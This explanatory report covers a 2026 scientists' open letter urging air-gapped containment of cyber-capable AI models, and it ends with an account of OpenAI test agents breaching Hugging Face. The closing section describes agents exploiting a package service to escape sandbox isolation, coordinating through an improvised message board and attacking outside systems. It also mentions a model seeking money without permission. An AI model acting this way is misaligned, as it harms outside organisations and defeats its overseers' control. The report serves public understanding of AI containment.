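# The October 2026 Scientists' Letter on Air-Gapping Cyber-Capable AI Models

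## Background: cyber-capable AI models, sandboxes and air gaps

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) is a public statement by some 400 scientists, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It was published on 13 October 2026, after several organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), disclosed over the summer that AI models under test had acted against people or companies outside the test. The signatories want organisations to initially keep hacking-capable models off the internet by default, and they want an international body to set standards for containing these models and record containment failures.

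Sandboxes and air gaps are computer security tools that researchers have long used to study viruses and other malicious software. Their use with AI models needs explaining, because a model can't act on a network until somebody connects it to one.

### From language model to agent

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It can write a command for a computer but cannot run it, so developers connect the model to a second program, called a harness. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Whenever the model writes a command, the harness runs it on a computer and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another command, and this cycle sometimes continues for many hours. A model that uses tools in this way, over many steps and with little human direction, is called an AI agent.

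*The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) separates an agent into four layers: the model, the harness, the execution environment where commands run, and the outside tools the agent can call. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are six large technology companies, gave this account to a US House subcommittee in June 2026. A model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous when it has a command line and a network connection. An air gap changes the environment around the model without changing the model itself.

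### Cyber-capable models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A cyber-capable model is one that can find and exploit flaws in computer systems with little human help. The signatories use the term without defining it, and there is no agreed test score that a model must reach to qualify. A model can be cyber-capable without being trained specifically for hacking. Meserole pointed to Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which did extraordinarily well at hacking even though their developers trained them for a wide range of tasks.

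The skill is dual-use because attackers and defenders both need to find weak spots in a program or network, whether to exploit or repair them. AISI used frontier models to search its own cloud systems for weaknesses and found settings that needed correcting. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, by British officials, describes how a government centre is exploring the use of such models for defence across the public sector. Among attackers, Meserole listed groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea that had used advanced agents in their operations, along with fairly unskilled criminals who sold AI-generated ransomware.

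Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on the target. Meserole expects the effect to be strongest on small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. Skilled attackers used to ignore many of them as not worth the effort, but automation greatly reduces the effort needed. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an August open letter backed by multiple companies, describes a limited "defenders' window" in which organisations can use AI to fix weaknesses that have built up over years.

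To keep attackers from using models' cyber skills, developers train the models to refuse harmful requests and run separate filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous exchanges. Neither safeguard can always distinguish defenders from attackers. Information Age reported that safeguards in OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools hindered Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, when it tried to analyse a July attack on its own systems. The company turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

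### Why testers switch the safeguards off

A cyber evaluation tests how well a model can carry out hacking tasks. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers hide a piece of data, the flag, and the model has to reach it. Small tasks test a single skill, while larger ones require the model to chain many steps together in a cyber range, a simulated network that imitates real systems. Testers repeat each exercise because results vary between attempts, which they call runs.

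OpenAI described one such evaluation by AISI. The agents had instructions to act as cybersecurity experts, break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. The instructions also identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope, but written instructions do not block access.

Developers run these tests to learn what a model can do before releasing it to the public. OpenAI's safety policy has a "Critical" level for cyber capability and, according to the newsletter Platformer, commits the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches it until OpenAI has specified matching safeguards.

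A model that refuses to hack will score badly on a hacking test however capable it is, but testers want to know what somebody could do with the model after getting past its refusals. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute, as a trusted partner of the developers, can turn off their classifiers to bring out a model's underlying capability.

The case for internet access is similar. Human attackers can use online tools, manuals and catalogues of known flaws, and an agent without these may look weaker than it would be in an attacker's hands. AISI's agents also needed to download software for the task. Testers therefore have good reasons to connect the model in a cyber evaluation to the internet, even though it is often more dangerous than the version the public will use.

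### Degrees of isolation

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to limit what a program or AI agent can reach. These limits vary, so knowing that a model was "in a sandbox" is not enough to know what it could reach. In its July evaluation, for example, AISI used sandboxes that kept the agents away from the institute's other systems but let them access the internet.

Suppose testers build a cyber range that imitates a small parcel-delivery firm, with a website, a mail server and a customer database. They give the agent a virtual machine to work from, which is a computer imitated in software, and tell it to fetch the flag, a file in the database.

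With *open internet access*, the agent can reach the parcel firm's three servers and every public server. It can download a scanning tool or read the manual for the database software. It can also open an account on a website, write to a stranger or probe a real company's network, with only its instructions and training to stop it.

With *a list of permitted addresses*, a filter between the virtual machine and the internet blocks every connection except those to listed sites, such as one for software tools and one for manuals. The agent can't contact other servers directly, but it can still do anything the permitted sites let visitors do. If one of those sites accepts uploads from anyone, the agent can publish files there. The protection therefore depends on how carefully the testers chose the sites.

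*A sandbox with no intended outside route* is stricter. The testers copy the tools and manuals in beforehand, and the network settings let the agent reach only the three servers. But the physical computer running the virtual machine usually still has a network connection, if only because the testers work through it or because the model runs in a data centre somewhere else. Software keeps the agent away from that connection, but software has flaws and people make mistakes in settings, and a cyber-capable model is by definition good at finding such weaknesses. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

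With an *air gap*, the range, the virtual machine and the computers that run the model all sit on a network with no link to the internet or any other outside network. The agent can reach the parcel firm's servers and, if it breaks out of the virtual machine, the other computers on the isolated network, but nothing beyond that network. The model has to run inside the air gap too, because a harness would need an internet connection to send text to a distant data centre. People then carry tools in and results out by hand, which is slow. The scientists use "airgapping" to mean "disconnecting from the internet", a slightly looser definition, since a computer without internet access may still be linked to an office network that has it.

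### Containment and alignment

All of these arrangements are forms of containment, the technical barriers and procedures that keep a model's actions within permitted limits. Developers who work on alignment try to make the model's own goals and behaviour match what they and their users intend. In the parcel-firm test, a well-aligned agent would leave strangers' servers alone even with open internet access, whereas a badly aligned one might look for them but could not reach them from behind an air gap.

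Containment is also easier to check than alignment. Meserole observed that the model and the harness fail in probabilistic, hard-to-predict ways, whereas the execution environment and the tools are better suited to deterministic controls, which act the same way every time. An engineer can inspect a network and establish that no connection leads out of it, but nobody can yet establish by inspecting a model that it will never attempt something its developers did not intend. The evidence for alignment comes largely from watching models in tests, and that evidence has become harder to trust. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. AISI concluded from its own July incident that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

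A protection is high-assurance if strong evidence shows that it holds even against a capable adversary. An air gap can meet that standard more easily than a software sandbox because fewer things have to work correctly. But an air gap doesn't work for a model whose customers want it to browse the web or send email. The safety of those models has to depend on both alignment and looser kinds of containment, and the signatories call for more research on both.

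A containment failure is an event in which a model acts on systems outside the limits its operators intended, whether or not it breaks out of its sandbox. AISI stresses that its agents did not escape their sandbox in July, but the incident was still a containment failure because they used internet access that the testers had given them to act on real people and organisations.

### Cyber capability in late 2026

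In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the institute's simulation of an attack on a small and weakly defended company network. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a harder simulated network, with stronger security controls and no planted way in, in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face breach, failed every time. Testers therefore had to contain much more capable models at the end of the year than in July.

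Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three reasons not to read the result as 12 successes against a real company: AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the simulated network, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. The missing security team is probably the most serious, since an alert defender might remove an intruder long before the fifth hour. The missing safeguards matter a lot for judging the public version of the model, but hardly at all for judging containment during tests, because testers often run models without them.

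Results are less lopsided in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers challenges on real software and hardware products. The older of the two Astra models succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

Observers disagree about whether the newest models' abilities should have been a surprise. Meserole told the subcommittee in June that the models were on a trend line that had been visible for years. His main numerical example was a software engineering benchmark on which Mythos scored 93%, while researchers in early 2025 had forecast a top score of 87% for early 2026. AISI measured hacking ability more directly, by estimating the length of the cyber tasks, in human experts' working time, that models can complete 80% of the time. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every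 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend. AISI calls its curve an imperfect model, but its figures are a better guide to hacking ability than the software engineering benchmark, and they suggest that progress sped up.

Open-weight models are also gaining cyber skills. AISI found that the best one it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for models from 2025. If the lag stays that size, any model a developer keeps behind an air gap today will have a downloadable counterpart within a year, which no developer will be able to contain.

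### Timeline, April to December 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic publishes the system card, a technical safety document, for Claude Mythos Preview, which Meserole cited in June.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces an attack on its systems. OpenAI identifies its own models as the source days later, according to the Center for AI Safety.
- 28 July: AISI detects the incident in its own cyber testing.
- 30 July: Anthropic discloses breaches by its models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) later reports that the company has stopped its cyber testing.
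- 27 August: More than 100 companies publish their open letter on cyber defence, the subject of Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).
- 13 October: The scientists publish their letter, and The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) appears the same day.
- 1 December: AISI publishes the Zero Energy results.

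## What the letter says

The body of *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* is under 400 words long. It has two paragraphs that describe the problem and state principles, followed by three recommendations and the signatories' names. The scientists name no company and describe no specific incident. Individual words such as "initially" and "must" matter a lot in so short a text, and some news reports dropped or replaced them.

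### Two readings of the incidents

The scientists begin with organisations whose AI models "bypassed insufficiently sandboxed environments to compromise the systems of external organizations". They say these incidents can be seen as evidence for the importance of alignment, which would make models "operate predictably", or as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", which stronger sandboxes and procedures could have prevented.

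The choice between these views affects both the remedy and how much blame the operators bear. A company whose model misbehaves can plead that alignment is an unsolved problem. That excuse is much weaker for a poorly isolated network, because security engineers have been isolating networks for decades.

The signatories accept both views and ask for better alignment as well as "stronger sandbox technology". This seems right for at least some of the cases. The Center for AI Safety described the test environments in Anthropic's breaches as "supposedly sealed-off", which points to a lapse by the operators. But one model also tried to access money without permission, which a well-aligned model would not have done however weak the sandbox was.

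Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (Reuters, 2026) reports that he has argued the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. His view may be closer to the signatories' than this suggests, since they never mention existential risk, and a lapse in standard security practice is an engineering failure. They warn about "exposed critical infrastructure" and expect that, without immediate changes, the incidents will continue and future ones will be "far more damaging". They give no figures or argument for this forecast, although the rapid growth in models' hacking ability during 2026 makes it plausible.

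### Containment at once, air gaps at first

The first recommendation is that organisations "developing, deploying, and testing cyber-capable AI models" should "immediately adopt high-assurance containment systems" and should "exercise caution, and initially default to airgapping cyber-capable models". The letter gives no end date for the containment systems.

A default is weaker than a ban because it allows exceptions. Its main effect would be that testers have to justify connecting to the internet, whereas now they may have to persuade colleagues that an air gap is worth the trouble. The scientists don't explain what would justify an exception or who would have to approve it. Earlier in the letter, they give air-gapping as just one example of the "strong sandboxing mechanisms" they want in the short term, so a tester with a very strict sandbox but no air gap could claim to follow that sentence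 while departing from the default.

Some of these organisations could follow the recommendation more easily than others. A developer can train and study a model on its own isolated machines, and an outside tester such as AISI can build an isolated range, though the work would be slower and less convenient for both. But a company that sells access to a model over the internet can't disconnect the model without cutting off its customers. Read literally, the default would therefore take the strongest public models off the market for a while.

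Milder readings are possible. Perhaps the scientists would accept customers talking to a model online as long as its tools could not reach the internet. Or they may mean deployment inside closed networks, such as a power company running a model on an isolated system to look for weaknesses in its own control software. The wording is ambiguous, but the scientists clearly expect some models to have internet access, since they also give a rule for those models.

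### The balance rule for connected models

The rule applies to "all internet-connected AI models", whether or not they are cyber-capable. The scientists want containment systems to permit fewer actions when operators are less able to predict that those actions will not cause a security failure, an ability the letter calls "currently limited". The scientists give misaligned goals as one possible cause of failure. A model could also cause one by misunderstanding an instruction or by obeying malicious text on a web page.

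Suppose a delivery firm uses an internet-connected agent to handle complaints about late parcels. If its permissions are narrow, the agent can only read one mailbox, look up tracking numbers in a copy of the delivery records and draft replies, which an employee checks and sends. The firm can list most of what might go wrong. A draft might be rude, contain a mistake or reveal another customer's address, but the employee has a chance to catch these errors. As long as the containment holds, the firm doesn't need to predict the model's behaviour very well, because even a badly misaligned model could do little with these tools.

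With a broad set of permissions, the agent has a command line on the firm's server, the password to the customer database, its own email account and access to any website. It could resolve many more complaints, for instance by tracing a parcel through other carriers' websites. But it might also find another carrier's password in an old email and log in to that company's systems to look for the parcel, although nobody had asked it to. The firm couldn't list every such possibility, so it would need good evidence of how the model behaves in situations that nobody has foreseen. The scientists consider this kind of prediction limited.

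There are many options between these two arrangements. For example, the firm could let the agent send replies and approve one refund of up to £20 per complaint. If the firm receives 200 complaints a day and the software enforces both limits, the agent can't pay out more than £4,000 a day in refunds. The firm can decide whether to accept that risk without knowing much about the model, and can raise the limit later if the agent does well.

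One can also express the idea as a sum, although the scientists do not. For each action that the containment system permits, multiply the probability that the model will take it by the damage it would do, and add up the results:

expected damage = Σ (probability of action × damage from action)

Containment removes actions from this sum or limits the damage they can do, whereas alignment makes harmful actions less likely. An operator who can't estimate how likely those actions are has to rely mostly on containment, which is probably why the scientists want more of it in the short term even though they consider alignment just as necessary.

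The rule doesn't specify how much predictive ability is enough for a given permission. Two firms could use the same model, grant it very different powers and both claim to have struck a balance. The scientists acknowledge that working out the balance is "a significant challenge" and expect it to take collaboration between AI and security researchers. For now, the rule can guide people who design permissions, but an auditor would need something more exact.

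The rule got less attention than the air gap. Europa Press's *Más de 400 científicos de todo el mundo piden medidas más robustas* (2026) included it, but Reuters left it out.

### The international body and compulsory reports

The second recommendation is to establish an international body, "in consultation with governments" and a wide range of AI and cybersecurity experts. Its main job would be to standardise best practices "for the public good". These would cover alignment, as well as containment approaches that, "unlike airgapping, allow for greater access outside the sandbox", such as an internet connection. The body would therefore work on a problem the balance rule leaves open, which is how to give a model outside access without losing control of it.

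The body would also have a mandate "to record and track containment failures". The scientists do not propose that it license models, inspect laboratories or fine companies. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) uses the word "regulator" in its headline, which suggests more power than they asked for. A report by the Spanish news agency EFE, published as CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026), also added to the proposal the task of supervising how AI systems operate.

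The third recommendation uses the strongest word in the letter, "must". Organisations "should" adopt containment systems, but security incidents involving containment failure "must be reported to the body and eventually made public". The scientists give two purposes for this transparency, learning and accountability, which could conflict. Engineers learn most from a frank and detailed report, but a company that expects blame has a reason to write a guarded one. Making reports compulsory only partly solves this, because a company can comply and still leave out a lot.

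"Eventually" allows a delay before publication. The scientists don't explain why, but one good reason would be to give the victim time to repair a weakness before other attackers read about it. They set no limit on the delay, so a report could in principle stay confidential for years.

The recommendations also set no minimum size for a reportable incident. Reuters described a registry of "significant security incidents", but the recommendations do not use the word "significant". If a model entered an outside company's server and left without doing damage, its operator might decide that the event was not significant and not report it. The scientists' wording would require the operator to report it, so other laboratories could learn from the failure.

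### What the scientists leave undefined

The letter does not define "cyber-capable", so it is unclear which models any of its advice about air gaps covers. A low threshold would include many ordinary coding models, some of which anyone can download, while a high one might include only a handful of frontier models. *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (Kervin, 2026) uses "hacking-capable" instead, which is easier to understand but no more exact.

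The term "cyber-capable" does not always come with a warning. TheWrap's *OpenAI and Over 100 Tech Companies Call for Collective Action* quoted the August industry letter on cyber defence, which urged leaders to "put cyber-capable AI in the hands of defenders". The two groups could both be right if the defenders work inside closed networks or with tightly limited permissions, but neither letter defines the term in a way that shows whether they mean the same models.

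A developer finds out how well a new model can hack by testing it, but the model should already be in a secure environment by then. A cautious developer would therefore have to treat every new frontier model as cyber-capable until tests showed otherwise.

"Initially" has at least three possible meanings. It could refer to the early life of each model, when a developer would keep it offline for some weeks of testing. It could mean the period before the international body publishes its standards, which might last years. Or the scientists may mean that air-gapping should remain the default until people can predict models' behaviour much better, and nobody knows when that will be. The second meaning fits the letter's structure best, because the body's standards are for approaches that allow more access than an air gap. But the scientists don't state this link.

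Some journalists added a condition that is not in the letter and that no developer could meet yet. Landymore (2026), in *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*, wrote that the scientists wanted AI systems off the internet "until they're proven safe", and the headline of dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026) included the same condition. EFE omitted the word "initially" and reported only that organisations should isolate their models completely.

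The scientists also don't name a law, penalty or authority that could make a company disconnect a model or report a failure. The word "must" has no legal force in an open letter, and an international body would normally need governments to give it legal power. Yet governments' only role in the letter is to be consulted while the body is set up.

The letter doesn't discuss money either. Someone would have to pay for the isolated computers, the extra staff time they require, and the body itself. The developers could afford to, but the body might find it harder to criticise them if it depended on their money. Small testing organisations and universities might not be able to study these models at all if they couldn't afford an air gap.

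### Reuters' account of voluntary commitments and oversight

Reuters reported that the researchers wanted advanced models to be "subject to independent oversight" and argued that "voluntary industry commitments were not enough". It also said the signatories asked for strict containment standards while governments worked towards a "more formal oversight regime". The body of the letter, as it stood on 13 October, does not contain the words "voluntary", "independent" or "oversight", and the scientists do not discuss companies' promises in it.

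No known press release explains the difference. The letter's website lists media contacts, so a Reuters reporter may have spoken to an organiser or received additional material. The one statement found from a signatory does not support the wording. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, told BetaKit that the scientists were concerned about models "breaking containment during testing" and had drafted the letter after talking to people in the AI and security communities. He did not mention voluntary commitments or independent oversight in the remarks BetaKit published.

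The simplest explanation is that Reuters described what the proposals seem to imply. People who want compulsory reporting to an international body presumably don't think voluntary disclosure is enough, and such a body would give outsiders some view of what companies do. The same article mentioned a White House accord under which Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made voluntary safety commitments, so the contrast with compulsory reporting was easy to draw. EFE's addition about supervision suggests that it read the proposal the same way, although both agencies could have worked from the same unpublished material.

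A separate letter from September may also have caused confusion. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported that more than 100 AI experts had called for "more independent oversight" of the most advanced AI companies. That phrase is very close to Reuters' wording, but there is no evidence that Reuters mixed up the two letters.

The October signatories did not sign a statement that voluntary commitments are inadequate. Many of them may well believe this, but Reuters' sentence is not good evidence that about 400 scientists do.

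## Who drafted and signed the letter

David Lie, the University of Toronto professor who spoke to BetaKit, is the only drafter named in press coverage of the letter. Lie said that "we" drafted it, which leaves the number of drafters unclear. The letter's website lists media contacts, but they did not necessarily help write it. Headlines focused on Hinton and Bengio, but there is no evidence that either worked on the text.

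There is no sign of a campaign group behind the letter. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* credits only scientists in its title and mentions no sponsor.

The organisers seem to have collected most of the signatures privately before publishing anything. A Saskatchewan news site carried a Canadian Press story at 4 a.m. on 13 October, the day of release, that already named several signatories, so the reporter had almost certainly seen the letter in advance.

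### How many people signed

Early reports differ slightly on the number of signatories. Reuters counted around 400 from 34 countries on 13 October, and Europa Press gave 415 a day later. The letter's page lists 420. CNN Chile published an EFE report that also gives 420, from more than 30 countries, though its headline has "more than 410".

The reported totals probably differ because the organisers kept adding names after publication and reporters checked at different times. On 16 October Kervin still gave the number as more than 400, and no total above 420 has turned up, so 420 is the best available figure.

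### Where they work

The organisers listed the signatories alphabetically, with an institution and a country for each. The first 119 names, from Nael Abu-Ghazaleh to Joshua Garcia, make up 28% of the list. Of these, 41 work in the United States, 14 in Canada, 9 in the United Kingdom, 7 in France, and 5 each in Belgium, Germany, Italy and Sweden. The other 28 work in 18 other countries. In total, 55 work in North America, 54 in Europe, and ten in the rest of the world, with none in Africa.

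Seven of the 119 signatories are at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, which has a large security faculty, and five are at the University of Toronto. Colleagues often pass such letters to each other, so these clusters may reflect who knew the organisers as much as where concern was greatest.

A sample that stops at "Garcia" can mislead because surnames are not spread evenly across countries. Scaled up to 420 names, the sample's 14 signatories in Canada would become about 49, but BetaKit counted nearly 70 Canadians. Its three signatories in Spain would become about 11, but Europa Press found seven, all at the IMDEA Software Institute or the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid. Part of the Canadian gap may exist because the organisers listed the country of each person's institution, while BetaKit, a Canadian news outlet, might have included Canadians who work abroad.

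The problem is worst for China. Haixin Duan of Tsinghua University in Beijing is the only one of the 119 at a Chinese institution, but several of the most common Chinese surnames, such as Li, Liu, Wang and Zhang, come after Garcia in the alphabet, so the full list could include a fair number of other scientists in China, or none. Duan's signature shows that support extended beyond the United States and its allies, though it isn't evidence of what the Chinese government would accept.

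### Their fields

Nearly everyone in the sample is an established academic. All 119 have a "Prof." or "Dr." before their names, and 98 are professors. The organisers did not list fields, but judging by their best-known work, roughly half of the people in the sample are mainly security or privacy researchers.

The security researchers cover most of their discipline. Dan Boneh of Stanford is a cryptographer, and David Basin of ETH Zurich uses mathematics to check whether security protocols work as intended. Herbert Bos of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam looks for weaknesses in operating systems and processors. Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon studies how ordinary people cope with passwords and privacy settings. Davide Balzarotti of Eurecom, a French research institute, analyses malicious software, which regularly involves running it inside sandboxes.

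The AI researchers include Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia, who works on systems that keep finding new problems to learn from, and Yejin Choi of Stanford, known for studying common sense in language models. Yarin Gal of Oxford works on ways to measure how uncertain a model is about its own output, which is close to the prediction problem behind the letter's balance rule. EFE also named Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, as a signatory.

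Some people belong to both groups. Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari, for example, was among the first to study how attackers can fool or corrupt machine-learning systems. A few others work in more distant fields. Ron Deibert directs the Citizen Lab in Toronto, which investigates digital spying on activists and journalists. Paul De Hert is a legal scholar in Brussels, and Priya Donti of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applies machine learning to power grids.

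Hinton and Bengio have signed many warnings about AI, as BetaKit pointed out, and a sceptic could dismiss one more. Security researchers such as Bos and Balzarotti are harder to dismiss on the claim that somebody isolated a test system badly, because judging such things is their profession. Their expertise counts for less on the letter's forecast of "far more damaging" incidents. That depends partly on how quickly models improve and how careful companies become, and security researchers have no special method for predicting either.

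The signatories also have a modest interest in the letter's call for more research on AI safety and containment, since many of them would be well placed to get the money if governments agreed. Most scientists who call for research in their own field are in the same position, so this is a reason to check the signatories' arguments but not much of a reason to doubt their sincerity.

### Company staff and public advisers

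None of the 119 listed an AI developer as their employer. Dan Bogdanov seems to be the only one who listed a company. He gave both the Estonian Academy of Sciences and Cybernetica, an Estonian technology firm. But professors often advise companies or work for them part-time, which a list with one or two affiliations per person wouldn't show. The remaining 301 names could also include company employees.

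If few laboratory employees signed, the letter probably lacks the people who know the failed test environments best. Their absence would not mean that they disagree with the letter. An employee of OpenAI or Anthropic would have had to sign a text that says incidents like their employer's can be seen as "an irresponsible lapse", and many might decline for that reason while agreeing with every recommendation.

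Several signatories advise governments or work with public bodies. The Canadian Press reported that Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis co-lead the research programme at the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and that Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, had recently joined Prime Minister Mark Carney's new AI advisory council. They can raise the proposals directly with officials, which most of the other signatories can't, but their signatures don't commit the institute or the Canadian government to anything.

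The Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, has published its own containment advice. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment*, academics at the university and the institute wrote the guidance, which covers ways to keep AI agents from causing harm beyond their intended tasks. Organisations can adapt it to their own level of risk. In this it resembles the letter's balance rule more than its air-gap default, which starts from the same strict setting for every organisation with a cyber-capable model.

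### Two earlier letters

Hinton and Bengio had signed two other prominent appeals about a year earlier, alongside quite different co-signers. The first, the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI systems must never do or be used for, such as launching nuclear weapons, carrying out mass surveillance or copying themselves without human involvement. It mainly demanded binding rules and left open how governments should establish them.

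*Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) lists more than 200 individual supporters and over 70 organisations. Former presidents and ministers from six places, including Italy, Colombia and Taiwan, backed the call, as did the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, the actor Stephen Fry and the writer Yuval Noah Harari. People from AI companies also signed, including the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and current or former staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Baidu. Signing may have been easier for them because a call for future limits on everyone doesn't accuse their employers of past negligence.

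The second appeal came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the Skype co-creator Jaan Tallinn. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) dates it to 22 October 2025. The appeal's supporters wanted a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

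Politicians, entrepreneurs, religious leaders and artists signed the superintelligence appeal alongside scientists, and the number of signatories rose quickly. Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* reports more than 850 public figures, while BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reports over 1,500 people. Counts for the cybersecurity letter range only from around 400 to 420, which would fit a list that the organisers had largely completed beforehand. If so, the totals are a poor measure of which cause has more support, because the cybersecurity total depends mostly on how many scientists the organisers contacted and the superintelligence total on how widely the appeal spread.

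Supporting each of the three texts also requires different beliefs. A supporter of the superintelligence ban has to take seriously a kind of AI that did not exist when the institute published its text. A security researcher can support the cybersecurity letter because of incidents that companies have already admitted, without holding any view on superintelligence. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* describes the same pattern in older appeals, whose signatories changed along with the ideas. LeCun, for instance, did not sign the October 2026 letter but had earlier endorsed the Asilomar Principles, a set of guidelines for AI research, together with leaders of AI laboratories.

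### The signatures as evidence of expert opinion

The organisers have not said how many people they asked to sign, so the number of signatures does not show what share of AI or security researchers wants cyber-capable models behind an air gap. If they wrote to 500 scientists, 420 signatures would mean that 84% agreed, which would be remarkable. If they wrote to 10,000, 420 signatures would be about 4%, and the other 9,580 people might have disagreed, disliked a sentence or never opened the email.

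It is also hard to know how much of the text each signatory supports. Signatories can't amend a letter, and most will accept a sentence they doubt if they agree with the rest. One signatory might care mainly about public incident reports and regard air-gapping as symbolic. Others might disagree about how long "initially" lasts. A survey could separate these views by asking a random sample of researchers about each recommendation separately.

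The letter is much better evidence that concern about containment extends beyond the small circle around Hinton and Bengio who usually warn about AI. Hundreds of professors from 34 countries, many with no public record of campaigning on the subject, said under their own names that current practice is inadequate.

In June 2026, other experts, a group of executives and technical leaders from the United States and allied countries, published the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, addressed to the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. They agreed that AI had made it far easier to find software flaws and write code to exploit them, but they wanted the government to lift its export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and to assess AI risks through an open, scientific process.

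They wrote before Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the July incidents, so some may have become more cautious since. The two letters conflict directly only if the scientists' air-gap default covers models that customers use over the internet. If it covers only testing and early development, a security expert could have signed both.

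## The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the live systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The breach fits the scientists' description of models compromising outside organisations, and it has an unusually full public record. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, and OpenAI took another week to find out that its own agents were responsible.

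### The test and its intended isolation

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cyber evaluation with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a flag. As is usual in such tests, OpenAI ran its models without classifiers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test also lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviews that restrain the company's public products.

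In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". Each agent ran in a sandbox with no direct internet access, and OpenAI did not intend the agents to communicate with each other. They could install software through an internal package service, which had its own internet connection to fetch the packages. The isolation therefore depended on the service doing nothing for the agents except supplying packages. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service, reached the internet through it and used it to leave each other messages. "Highly isolated" seems an overstatement, because thousands of hacking agents shared access to one program that was connected to the internet.

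Two models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month. The other was an internal research model of similar size, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents and never meant to release. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, though they couldn't rule out a small contribution from other models. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

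OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. Most agents seem never to have come across the board, so the low overall share doesn't mean that most would have refused. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined in.

### Two months of warning signs

The trouble began in training, well before the July test. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent had no permission to reach. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service. Four days later another agent left a note in the service asking other agents to upload a file it needed. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an unofficial message board.

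By 26 May, agents had used the package service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. OpenAI reports that its responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the message board, and that the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

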